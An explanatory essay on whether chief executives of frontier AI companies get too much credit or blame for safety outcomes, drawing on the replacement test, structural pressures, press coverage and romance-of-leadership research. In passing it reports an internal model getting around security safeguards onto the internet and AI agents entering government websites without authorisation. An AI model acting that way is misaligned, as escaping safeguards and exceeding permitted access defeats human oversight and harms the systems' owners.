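# Do chief executives get too much credit and blame for AI safety?

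## What does it mean to credit or blame a chief executive for AI safety?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about how safely these companies work, and the disagreement often becomes one about whether to trust the chief executive. In *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, the essayist Luise Freese (2026) finds this shift itself worrying.

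In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, although nothing had gone wrong. The delay can be credited to Amodei himself, who has worked on AI's dangers since 2016. It can also be explained by the company's circumstances. OpenAI had already paused training its strongest models in September, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a public statement on pacing the technology, and the White House was planning to vet new models before release. On this explanation, Anthropic did roughly what any company in its position would have done.

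Both stories have evidence behind them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on what its builders choose to do and on how societies govern it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage on the delay, in which Amodei denies that any incident prompted it and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the other side, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI paused after an internal model got around security safeguards and onto the internet, and that both companies admit that slowing down makes them lose ground. The commentator M.G. Siegler had noticed a lull at the frontier as early as August, and in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back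 From the AI Frontier?* (2026) he compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, except that no formal agreement held the drivers back.

### The replacement test

One way to choose between the stories is to imagine someone else in the job. Gautam Mukunda, then an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, wrote a book based on this exercise. According to Harvard's *The making of a stellar president* (2012), he compared influential leaders, good and bad, with others who might have held their jobs. In Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?*, he said that replacing a company's leader with the deputy, or with the candidate who almost got the job, usually makes little difference to how the company does. Occasionally the leader matters enormously, and Mukunda sees little in between. Big Think likened the idea to wins above replacement, a baseball statistic for how many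 more games a team wins with a given player than with a readily available substitute.

The usual business example is Jack Welch, the celebrated former head of General Electric. The Drucker Institute's *A Great Leader, Filtered Or Unfiltered* summarises Mukunda's view that, without Welch, another executive would have emerged at General Electric and done very similar things. Mukunda drew heavily on the history of American presidents, so his answer to how much leaders matter, "usually not much, occasionally a great deal", is only a hypothesis about AI companies.

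The exercise does give a usable definition. An executive's contribution to a safety outcome is the gap between what happened and what would have happened under another plausible chief executive, in the same seat at the same moment. Write Y(a) for the outcome under the actual executive and Y(r) for the outcome under a replacement r. The contribution is then

Y(a) − average of Y(r),

where the average runs over the people the board might really have picked, with more weight on the likelier ones. Overattribution means giving someone more credit or blame than this gap supports. Underattribution means giving them less.

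Nobody can observe Y(r). Management scholars estimate a related quantity, the CEO effect, by comparing results across companies and chief executives. Casual observers lack such comparisons and may well overestimate it. Schyns and Bligh (2007), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Romance of Leadership*, describe a tendency to hold leaders responsible for a company's performance while disregarding other factors.

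At Anthropic the result depends a good deal on who r is. Amodei is one of seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, lists his sister Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. At least two other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, had signed the same statement on pacing as Amodei. If one of them had been chief executive in November, the delay would probably have happened anyway. Amodei's personal share would then be small, though the founding group's could still be very large. His share would be larger if r were an outside manager with no history in AI safety.

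The date of the swap matters too, because a late swap will leave out most of what a founder did. Someone who took over from Amodei in November 2026 would have inherited staff, habits and a public reputation that he had spent years helping to build, whereas someone who had led from 2021 might have built a very different company.

In his 1967 article *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein separated the question of whether another person in the same position would have acted differently from the question of whether the action changed the result. An executive can take a step that nobody else in the job would have taken, and it can still make almost no difference to the result.

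Greenstein also thought the useful question was when leaders matter. An essay at Good Authority, a political science site, describes two situations in which they mostly do not. One is routine business, where leaders are interchangeable. The other is an emergency, which Robert Jervis compared to a room on fire, where everyone runs for the door whatever their temperament. OpenAI's September pause looks closer to an emergency. A model had got past its safeguards, and most chief executives would have felt they had to do something, though they might have patched the safeguards and carried on. Anthropic's delay had no such trigger, which makes it better evidence about the people in charge.

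### What a successor would inherit

Structural causes are those that would remain if the chief executive were replaced. Three matter most for AI companies.

Ownership and control determine who can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a company owned by the seven founders will hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Public investors split the other 49.9% however many shares they buy, so they could not vote down a costly delay even if they all wanted to. A separate trust elects most of the board. These arrangements are part of the company's structure, but they widen the founders' freedom to act. Management scholars use the term "managerial discretion" for the freedom that owners, industry and law leave to an executive.

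When executives talk about "the race", they mean competition. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to companies that don't. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman talked to staff in September about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, and added that agreement might be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* made the same point about getting every frontier developer to agree on a pace. Executives also see benefits in competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman credited it with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

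Public institutions are the legislatures, regulators, courts and governments that set limits on companies from outside. One example is the plan to vet models, which Siegler mentions. If a government office must test a model before release, the company has to wait for the test, whoever its chief executive is. According to Lotz, American states had done most of the regulating by late 2026.

Five chief executives come up again and again in arguments about AI safety:

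| Company | Chief executive | In the post since | Founder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2019 | Co-founder |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 2021 | Co-founder |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 2023 (head of DeepMind from 2010) | Co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2004 | Co-founder |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 2023 | Founder |

Unlike the other four, Hassabis runs a division and answers to the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet. All five founded the company or laboratory they lead, so the replacement test is hard to apply because there are almost no successions to study. The closest case lasted a few days in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, appointed two interim chiefs and then took him back.

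### Four levels of safety outcome

"Safety" covers several quite different things, and a chief executive's share need not be the same for each of them.

A chief executive can deserve a large share of the credit or blame for a company's commitments, meaning what it publicly promises, because one person can come close to making a commitment alone. Amodei announced in an essay under his own name that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Another executive might not have had the idea, or might have kept it private.

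Practices are what the staff do, including which tests they run, how they guard a model's files, and whether they hold a release back. Many more people shape these. In late September OpenAI postponed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, traced the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, explained the delay, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Altman may have set that bar, hired the people who applied it, or simply left them alone. Outsiders can't tell which, and a headline that credits him with the delay doesn't explain what he did.

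A company's incident count is weak evidence about its chief executive, because incidents depend partly on luck. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's August slowdown partly to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Whether a particular agent does this in a given week depends on the model, the test set-up, the other party's defences and chance. Two equally careful companies can easily have different numbers of incidents in a year, and the one that looks harder for incidents and reports them more openly will seem worse. A pattern of ignored warnings before an incident would be much stronger evidence.

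Last is the pace of the whole industry, meaning how soon dangerous capabilities arrive anywhere, and one person's share of that can be tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported an estimate of the effect of Anthropic's delay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model of AI progress, a six-week delay at one company set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The figure is small partly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. This bears on Greenstein's second question, because even if nobody but Amodei would have ordered the delay, by this estimate it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

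A chief executive's effect on pace is not necessarily negligible. Amodei's case for Anthropic rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. If rivals copied the delay, its effect would be much greater than three days. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and he says those companies then take an interest in it. But he also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, so founding a strong competitor may have sped up the industry more than any later delay slowed it.

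### Causing an outcome and answering for it

The replacement test is about who caused an outcome. The person who should answer for it, by explaining it, repairing it or paying for it, may be someone else.

If any plausible head of OpenAI would have run the same tests with the same tools, then Altman's causal share in the agents entering government websites would be near zero. It could still be right to make him answer for it, since he has authority over the staff and budget that could prevent the next case. An executive can also help cause a harm that someone else has to answer for. If an executive cuts the security team and leaves, and thieves steal a model a year later, much of the cause lies with that executive, but the successor has to face the regulator and fix the problem.

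Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting AI companies to be responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". This rule applies to companies and leaves open which individuals inside them should be held responsible. Fault also differs from the replacement gap, because an executive who did exactly what every rival would have done has a gap of zero but may still have been careless.

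Freese points out that nobody builds food safety on the hope that a chief executive has strong feelings about salmonella. The argument still depends on character mattering quite a lot. Freese wants rules that would survive a responsible chief leaving or a cautious founder changing their mind, and there would be little to fear from those events if any replacement would behave the same way.

### Hiding behind the race

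Attributing too little to chief executives is as much a mistake as attributing too much, and executives can use the first mistake to avoid blame. An executive can say "If we slow down, someone else will get there first" to present any decision as forced by the market.

Sometimes that is true. One can check by looking for companies under similar pressure that chose differently, or for a company that did what it had called impractical. An example of the first kind came in August 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026), OpenAI said it was deliberately slowing down, while Zuckerberg argued that the real danger lay in concentrating AI in a few companies. This suggests that competition did not force both companies into the same choice, but the evidence is only suggestive because Meta and OpenAI differ in much besides their chief executives, and OpenAI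 was also responding to its own incident. Siddiqui also reported that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription, so some of its restraint may have been due to that shortage rather than conscience.

Anthropic provides the second kind. It filed to go public in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its own AI research. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training on its own. Competition had therefore left it room to delay by at least six weeks, though it is hard to say how much more. Mowshowitz concludes overall that Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes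 forced to act by pressures that outsiders cannot easily see.

The replacement test can also miss the combined effect of several companies on the industry's pace. Suppose five companies are racing, and the date of some dangerous capability would hardly move if any one of them stopped. Each chief executive can correctly say that their own contribution to the pace is close to zero, and the five contributions still add up to almost nothing. Yet if all five companies stopped together, the date would move a great deal. For industry pace, the test therefore has to cover groups as well as individuals, and a fair account of what a chief executive did includes whether they tried to get the others to stop too.

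## How far do public accounts of AI safety centre on chief executives?

Journalists who cover AI safety write a great deal about chief executives, but writing about a chief executive doesn't necessarily mean treating them as the cause of what the company does. A long profile of Altman can leave open whether OpenAI would behave differently without him. How far an account centres on a chief executive depends on whether the writer explains the company's conduct by its leader's character, and on which other causes the writer gives.

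### Three men and their motives

In 2026, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, published *The AGI Chronicles*, a book about the people building advanced AI. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) condenses Roose's view of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis to about a page for business readers. It also draws on Roose's interviews and podcast appearances, so it is better evidence of how the three men are presented to business readers than of what the book contains.

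VandeHei's premise is that knowing what motivates each chief executive helps explain business strategies, public posturing and conflicts. He reads Amodei as "the survivalist", who believes he is building something like the atomic bomb and must finish before reckless people do. He reads Altman as "the seller", who wants the biggest and the fastest at almost any cost, for a purpose nobody can make out, and Hassabis as "the scientist", a purist stuck in a race he didn't want.

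The boldest causal claim is VandeHei's, that one can "fully trace" Amodei's warnings of catastrophe to the atomic bomb. Amodei used to give every new employee Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, and he has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But VandeHei's explanation excludes anything Amodei might have learned from a decade of working on AI.

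Szilard's reasoning was also about competition. He thought that once other people knew how to make the weapon, America had to build it or lose to Nazi Germany. Amodei similarly argues that reckless people will build powerful AI if Anthropic doesn't get there first. VandeHei treats this argument as a key to Amodei's personality, but it is a claim about the situation, and whether it is right doesn't depend on who holds it.

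VandeHei's portrait of Altman leaves out structural causes almost entirely. VandeHei credits Altman's gift for selling with OpenAI's enormous fundraising, its rapid growth, and its change from a nonprofit into a company about to sell shares. Yet Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, under a chief executive whom VandeHei describes in nearly opposite terms. Investors were evidently willing to fund companies led by very different personalities.

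VandeHei covers structural factors most in his portrait of Hassabis: the sale of DeepMind to Google, the AI race, and the head start of Hassabis's two rivals. VandeHei still ends with Hassabis's feelings, calling him probably the most tortured of the three.

None of the portraits mentions a board, a regulator or a law. They don't mention Sundar Pichai either, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet and is Hassabis's boss. An account of who can decide what Google does about AI would be hard to write without him. He may have been left out because he is a less colourful character. The page shows a habit of explaining AI companies by personality, but VandeHei isn't trying to explain anyone's safety record, so applying this to safety is the reader's inference.

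### Why did three rivals agree?

Three months earlier, in July 2026, Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* had described the same three men as "racing hardest" to build superhuman AI and noted that each had published detailed views on regulation within five weeks. All three wanted outsiders to test the strongest models before release. They also wanted a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous, with the United States setting the terms.

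They differed on who should have the last word:

- Amodei proposed a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a release from its first day.
- Hassabis proposed a standards body that industry would fund and government would oversee, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. It would start with voluntary reviews.
- Altman proposed an American-led international forum on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

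The headline is about people, but the reporters gave several causes unrelated to personality. In those same five weeks, the US government had twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's, because officials feared cyberattacks. Unlike most start-ups, large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a certification process, so critics worried about regulatory capture, where an industry's biggest firms shape the rules in their own favour.

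Read together, the two Axios pieces weaken the personal explanation. If a survivalist, a seller and a scientist arrive at nearly the same plan in the same five weeks, their different characters can't be why they agree. The cause must be something they share, which might be government pressure, commercial advantage or the same alarming test results. Character could better explain the differences between the plans, and Amodei's being the strictest does fit the portrait of him.

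### When journalists name the race

Some writers focus on executives because the law requires little of them. Pillay's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, published in *Time* in April 2025, argued that the decisions of private-sector leaders mattered "more than ever" because companies were releasing very advanced models every month while the Trump administration seemed uninterested in regulating them. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how much the law requires, and by July 2026 Washington had intervened twice.

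Pillay also discussed competition at length. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board until the crisis of November 2023, said AI teams had repeatedly had to cut corners to launch before a competitor. Hassabis said there was "probably too much" responsibility on the people leading the technology.

In December 2025 *Time* made "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. One of its covers showed eight people, among them Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg, sitting on a steel beam above a city. The magazine could have chosen the technology, as it did when it made the computer its Machine of the Year for 1982. But the choice is weak evidence about how anyone explains a safety record, because the award goes to people almost by definition and this one had as much to do with AI's reach as with its safety.

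The clearest counter-example is Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, published in *Fortune* in September 2026. Umoh pointed out that the limits Amodei was then proposing depended on coordination across the industry, and took this as an admission that safety conflicts with commercial and geopolitical competition. Altman suggested in an interview with the magazine that the leading companies were discussing collective action.

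Even so, Umoh's central question is what it means, as a matter of conscience, to warn of catastrophe and keep competing. The article appeared in a leadership newsletter under the headline "AI's leaders have a problem", and Umoh compared the executives' position with that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned the public. It is fair to present the structural cause and the personal question together, because competition explains why stopping alone is hard but doesn't settle what a person should do about that difficulty.

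### The same trait as credit and as blame

Anthropic's move toward a stock market listing prompted a run of articles about Amodei himself. Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, wrote that his leadership style had guided a remarkable rise and frustrated some investors. ION Analytics (2026), a financial news and data service, introduced him as a "philosopher CEO" whom many see as a modern Prometheus, then turned to the hubris that angers the gods in Greek tragedy. In a hostile April piece in The Washington Times (2026), the writer doubted the company's long-term prospects because of Amodei's leadership and called Claude "his" model. The writer's list of worrying headlines included a report that Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risk, a decision that an admirer could have cited as proof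 of Amodei's caution.

The management scholars Chao Chen and James Meindl studied this sort of coverage in *The Construction of Leadership Images in the Popular Press* (1991), using the case of Donald Burr, who founded the low-fare airline People Express. The airline began flying in 1981, grew quickly and won Burr a reputation as an inspiring new kind of manager. Its losses mounted after it bought a larger rival, Frontier Airlines, in 1985, and Burr agreed to sell People Express in 1986.

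Chen and Meindl analysed how the press described Burr over those years, including the metaphors writers used for him. As the airline declined, journalists revised his image to account for the failure, but they still portrayed him as recognisably the same character.

This doesn't prove that the press was wrong about Burr. He founded the airline and chose its strategy, and a founder's strengths can turn into weaknesses as a company grows. Chen and Meindl studied images and did not measure how much of the collapse he caused. But an explanation that fits any result should make a reader suspicious. If Amodei's conviction explains Anthropic's success this year and would explain its failure next year equally well, it isn't much of an explanation for either.

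### Amodei's reputation as a risk factor

Anthropic had to list the risks to investors in its share filing of October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in the filing Facebook (now Meta) made when it went public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted five of the threats, and *Fortune*'s headline listed Amodei's reputation alongside the end of humanity and a feud with the Pentagon. Nolan also reported Amodei's personal estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

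Reporters who read the same filing emphasised different things. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, mentioned the danger of losing key staff among the mundane risks, but focused on the speed of the technology, misuse, computing power and the company's dependence on a few customers. Mills named no executive. She expects the tension between Anthropic's safety promises and its commercial ambitions to grow because public investors will press the company to build better models than its competitors. This structural explanation would hold under any chief executive who had to answer to those investors.

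Many of the risks Anthropic listed are also outside Amodei's control. It grouped the risk factors about its governance structure separately. Ortutay quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even another developer's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a further warning, that Anthropic's stance on safety could itself attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

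The reputation item is weak evidence of how much Amodei affects safety. Lawyers put nearly anything into a risk section, because a company that leaves something out may face a lawsuit later, and Mowshowitz calls most of such a filing repetitious boilerplate. The item is also about what people think of Amodei rather than what he causes, and a chief executive's reputation can be a business risk even if the public overestimates their influence. If one of Anthropic's agents broke into a website, and any rival's agent would have done the same, customers might still blame Amodei and leave. The company would then lose money even though the blame was mistaken.

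### Who gets invited, and who signs

Governments deal with the industry largely through its chief executives. A photograph accompanying ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) shows Amodei and Zuckerberg taking questions next to President Trump after a White House meeting on AI on 29 September 2026. In May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. In September 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg together for a closed forum on AI, though he also invited union and civil-rights leaders.

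Chief executives have signed some public statements on AI safety personally, while other commitments have come from their companies. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later the White House announced voluntary safety commitments made by seven companies. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, to the announcement, and Microsoft, Google and Meta also sent people other than their chief executives.

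An invitation is poor evidence that chief executives get too much credit or blame. A president who wants a company to promise something has good reason to call the person who can commit it, whether or not that person's character had much to do with its record. Lawsuits that name executives are also poor evidence, since a court is looking for someone to answer for a harm. But these events give the public a partial view. People see a photograph of Amodei and Zuckerberg at a meeting, but not the investors' expectations or the rival's launch date that may have done more to shape what the two men could offer.

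### Counting explanations

A handful of prominent articles can show that public accounts of AI safety sometimes centre on chief executives, but not how often. Content analysis, in which researchers code a large sample of texts by fixed rules, can give a better estimate. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen coded 760 British news articles about AI from the first eight months of 2018 for *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), a study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. Industry supplied about a third of the people and organisations that journalists used as sources, nearly twice the share from universities. Roughly one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

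This evidence dates from well before ChatGPT, and it only covers who appears in articles. An article may quote Musk on the dangers of AI without using his actions to explain anything. Polls have a similar limit. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Someone might answer that way because they distrust Altman, or because they think any company in a race will cut corners. Asking about trust in named executives wouldn't separate these two reasons. A better question would describe an incident and ask whether it would have happened under a different chief executive.

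For news coverage, the thing to count is the causal statement, meaning any sentence in which a writer gives a reason for a safety outcome. Two people, working separately, would mark each one as personal (the leader's character, beliefs or style) or structural. The personal share is then

P = personal statements ÷ (personal + structural statements).

VandeHei's line about tracing Amodei's warnings to the bomb would count as personal if coders treat the warnings as a safety outcome. Mills's sentence about pressure from investors is structural. Amodei's belief that the reckless will get there first would need a separate category, because it is a personal belief about a structural fact. The sample would have to include ordinary news reports as well as profiles, since profiles are about a person by design and would raise P.

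A high P wouldn't prove overattribution, because sometimes the leader is the main cause. A fairer test would compare events where the evidence for the leader's role differs. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and Anthropic's delay in November would make a good pair, since only OpenAI had an incident to react to. If journalists follow the evidence, P should be clearly higher in coverage of Anthropic's delay. If P is about the same for both, journalists are probably attributing events to the chief executive regardless of the evidence.

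## Why do people explain results by leaders?

Before James Meindl studied Donald Burr's press coverage, he, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich argued in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985) that people generally exaggerate how much leaders contribute to an organisation's success or failure. A company's sales depend on thousands of decisions inside it, and on prices, rivals, laws and luck outside it. Nobody can follow all of that, and crediting or blaming the boss is a short explanation that feels complete.

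According to *'No More Heroes'* (Collinson, Jones and Grint, 2018), Meindl and his colleagues thought that explaining results by leaders also reassures people, because it makes unpredictable events look as if somebody controlled them. Leaders have reasons to encourage such explanations, and they can use language and symbols to suggest that someone is in charge.

Psychologists had already described a broader version of this habit. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that an instructor had told the writers which side to take, they guessed that the writers of pro-Castro essays liked Castro more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did. Lee Ross later used the term "fundamental attribution error" for this tendency to explain what people do by their character and give too little weight to their situation. The romance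 of leadership extends the error from what a leader does to what a whole company achieves.

### Very good years and very bad ones

Meindl and his colleagues (1985) first measured what share of *Wall Street Journal* headlines about 34 large American companies between 1972 and 1982 concerned the companies' leadership. According to *Is Charisma Hyper-Romanticism?* (Schyns, Felfe and Blank, 2007), leaders got the most attention when companies were doing very well or very badly. Meindl and his colleagues also looked at the whole economy, and found that articles about leadership in the business press became more common in good times, while doctoral dissertations on leadership became more common after bad times.

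Headlines are weak evidence of how people assign causes. Failing companies often replace their chief executives and journalists report the change, so leaders would get more coverage in bad years even if no journalist blamed them.

In the paper's three experiments, participants read a short description of a company whose performance had changed, then rated how much the leader, the subordinates and outside conditions had caused the change. The researchers varied the size of the change, and in some versions performance fell. Bligh and Schyns (2007), in *The Romance Lives On*, report that in all three experiments extreme outcomes, good or bad, led participants to favour the leader as the cause over equally likely alternatives.

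It isn't obvious that this is a mistake. Write a company's result, measured against the average company, as x = L + E, where L is what the chief executive contributed and E is everything else. If L and E are independent and both follow a bell curve, the best guess at the leader's part is

L ≈ k × x, where k = variance of L ÷ (variance of L + variance of E).

The fraction k is the CEO effect, and it doesn't depend on x. If chief executives account for a tenth of the differences between companies, the best guess is that they account for a tenth of any success, small or huge. On these assumptions, it is a mistake to give the leader a larger share of the credit for a huge success than for a small one.

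But the assumptions may not hold. If Mukunda is right that a few leaders matter enormously, L has much fatter tails than a bell curve, and a spectacular result is real evidence of an unusual leader. Meindl and his colleagues showed that people rely more on the leader to explain an outcome when it is extreme. The vignettes can't show whether people rely on the leader too much, because the companies are invented and there is no fact about who caused the result.

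### Do results look better when a leader gets the credit?

Two years later Meindl and Ehrlich went further, arguing that if people value leadership as an explanation, they should think better of the same results when a leader gets the credit.

*The Romance of Leadership and the Evaluation of Organizational Performance* (1987) reports an experiment in which 111 MBA students read a fact sheet with a company's sales, profits and share price. Everyone saw the same figures, but one paragraph attributed the company's performance to its leadership, the quality of its employees, changes in the market or changes in regulation, depending on the version. Students who read the leadership version rated the company as more profitable and less risky, and described its performance in more favourable terms.

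Hammond, Schyns and colleagues repeated the experiment for another paper called *The Romance of Leadership*, which appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2023. They first used the published statistics to calculate the size of the 1987 effect. The paragraph a student had read accounted for about 9% of the differences in the profitability ratings, 6% for risk, 12% for a combination of the two and 7% for the general impression, which are medium-sized effects by the usual standards of psychology. The researchers also had their plan peer-reviewed before they collected any data, which makes it hard to adjust an analysis afterwards until an effect appears.

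| Study | Participants | Explanations compared | Did crediting the leader improve the ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 original | 111 MBA students | Leader, employees, market, regulation | Yes, on all four measures |
| Replication 1 | 292 MBA students at 14 US business schools | The same four | No, after correction for running several tests |
| Replication 2 | 448 working adults | The same four | No |
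| Replication 3 | 589 working adults | Male leader, female leader or market, each with success or failure | No |
| Replication 4 | 594 working adults | As in replication 3 | No, and no effect on willingness to invest, buy, apply for a job or speak well of the company |

Running four tests gives four chances of a false positive, so for each test in the first two replications, Hammond's group used a significance threshold four times stricter than the one Meindl and Ehrlich used in 1987. At the 1987 threshold, the first replication showed a hint of an effect on general impressions, and the evidence was stronger when the group pooled the first two samples. In the pooled samples, the leadership version averaged 7.38 on an 11-point scale, the employee version 7.31 and the regulation version 6.88.

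The employee version did almost as well as the leadership version, which isn't what the romance theory predicts. The low score for regulation stands out. Perhaps readers thought less of profits that came from a rule change, a possibility the replicators raise.

People clicking through an online survey might have skipped the description, so the fourth replication kept it on the screen for at least a minute. This made no difference. Participants in the last two studies responded strongly to whether the company had succeeded or failed, so they were taking in the results. But who or what the description credited accounted for at most about 1% of the differences in ratings.

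Hammond and colleagues offer several guesses about why the replications did not match the 1987 study. The original students may have been taking a leadership course, so the subject was already on their minds. Readers today may trust figures more than stories. The company's results may also have been too ordinary to need an explanation, since the theory predicts the strongest effect when results are very good or very bad. Any of these could be true, but the original had 111 participants and the replications had 1,923 in total, so the simplest explanation is that the 1987 effect was never as big as it looked.

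These findings count against the claim that a leader's name makes people judge results more favorably. They provide little evidence about the older claim that people overestimate how much leaders cause results, because the replicators told participants what had caused the results instead of asking them. Hammond and her colleagues say their findings don't disprove the whole romance of leadership, and they point to other ways of studying it.

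One of those ways is a questionnaire that measures how much faith a person has in leaders. The replication paper describes work by Herrmann and Felfe (2009), in which people with high scores favoured projects whose leader had good prospects of success, even after the experimenters told them that the project's success did not depend on the leader. That comes close to showing a plain error, though only among people who already had faith in leaders. The questionnaire also doesn't consistently predict how people see a particular leader. Schyns, Felfe and Blank gave it to four groups of German students and asked them to judge a described leader. Students with more faith in leaders saw more vision and charisma in two of the groups (correlations of 0.38 and 0.29), but not reliably in the other two (0.12 and 0.01).

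### A game in which the cause is known

To show that people overestimate a leader's effect on a result, an experimenter has to know what caused the result. *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001) therefore used a game in which a group's size largely determines whether it succeeds.

Weber (2015) explains the game in *The Economics of Effective Leadership*. Each member of a group chooses how much effort to make, from 0 to 100, and the group does only as well as its least hard-working member. A luxury hotel works a bit like this, because one dreadful evening can undo the efforts of everybody else. The payoffs he gives fit a simple formula:

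payoff = 100 + 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

If everyone gives 100, everyone gets 200. Someone who gives nothing is sure to get 100, but someone who gives 100 gets 0 if a colleague gives nothing.

Nobody gains by letting the others down, so the only obstacle is doubt about what they will do. That doubt grows with the size of the group. Suppose each of the other members independently gives 100 with probability p and otherwise gives nothing. Giving 100 then has a higher expected payoff than giving nothing only if the chance that all the others give 100 is more than one half. With one partner, p must be above 50%. With nine others, p⁹ must be above one half, so a player must be about 93% sure of each of them.

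Earlier experiments had shown exactly this pattern. Small groups almost always reached the best outcome, and large groups rarely did.

Weber and his colleagues put participants into pairs or into groups of about ten and had them play eight rounds. After the second round, one randomly chosen participant gave a short speech urging everyone to choose high effort. As the researchers had predicted, the small groups did well and the large ones did badly, whatever the leader said. Participants who rated the leaders still gave the leaders of small groups credit for success and blamed the leaders of large groups for failure.

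This is convincing because the leaders were chosen at random. Leaders of pairs were no more gifted, on average, than leaders of groups of ten, so a consistent gap between their ratings has to come from the size of the group. In a 1996 draft of the paper, Weber and his colleagues also described a second experiment in which both large and small groups ended up cooperating. Participants gave a second leader less credit than the first, which may mean that whoever is in charge when results improve gets most of the credit.

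Each participant saw one group, heard one speech and watched what happened next, so it was reasonable to guess that the speech had worked. They would have needed to see many groups of different sizes to know better. The public is in much the same position with AI companies, since it has seen only one OpenAI, nearly always under Sam Altman.

Leaders can matter in games like those Weber and his colleagues studied. In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (2007), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let managers send messages to groups that had got stuck at low effort. Managers who asked for high effort and explained why it would benefit everybody did better than managers who relied on raising bonuses. But participants can still misjudge which leaders made a difference.

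### Blame climbs higher than credit

The 1985 theory predicts that people give leaders too much credit and too much blame. Later evidence suggests that people blame those at the top more readily than they credit them. Bligh and Schyns describe a 2003 study by Donald Gibson and Scott Schroeder, who asked people to assign credit and blame at different levels of an organisation. People blamed senior managers more than junior staff for failures, but rank made little difference to the credit they gave for successes. They also gave a group less credit and less blame than an individual, even though only the label differed. If that holds outside the laboratory, people will assign less blame for a release when they read "OpenAI released it" than when they read "Altman released it".

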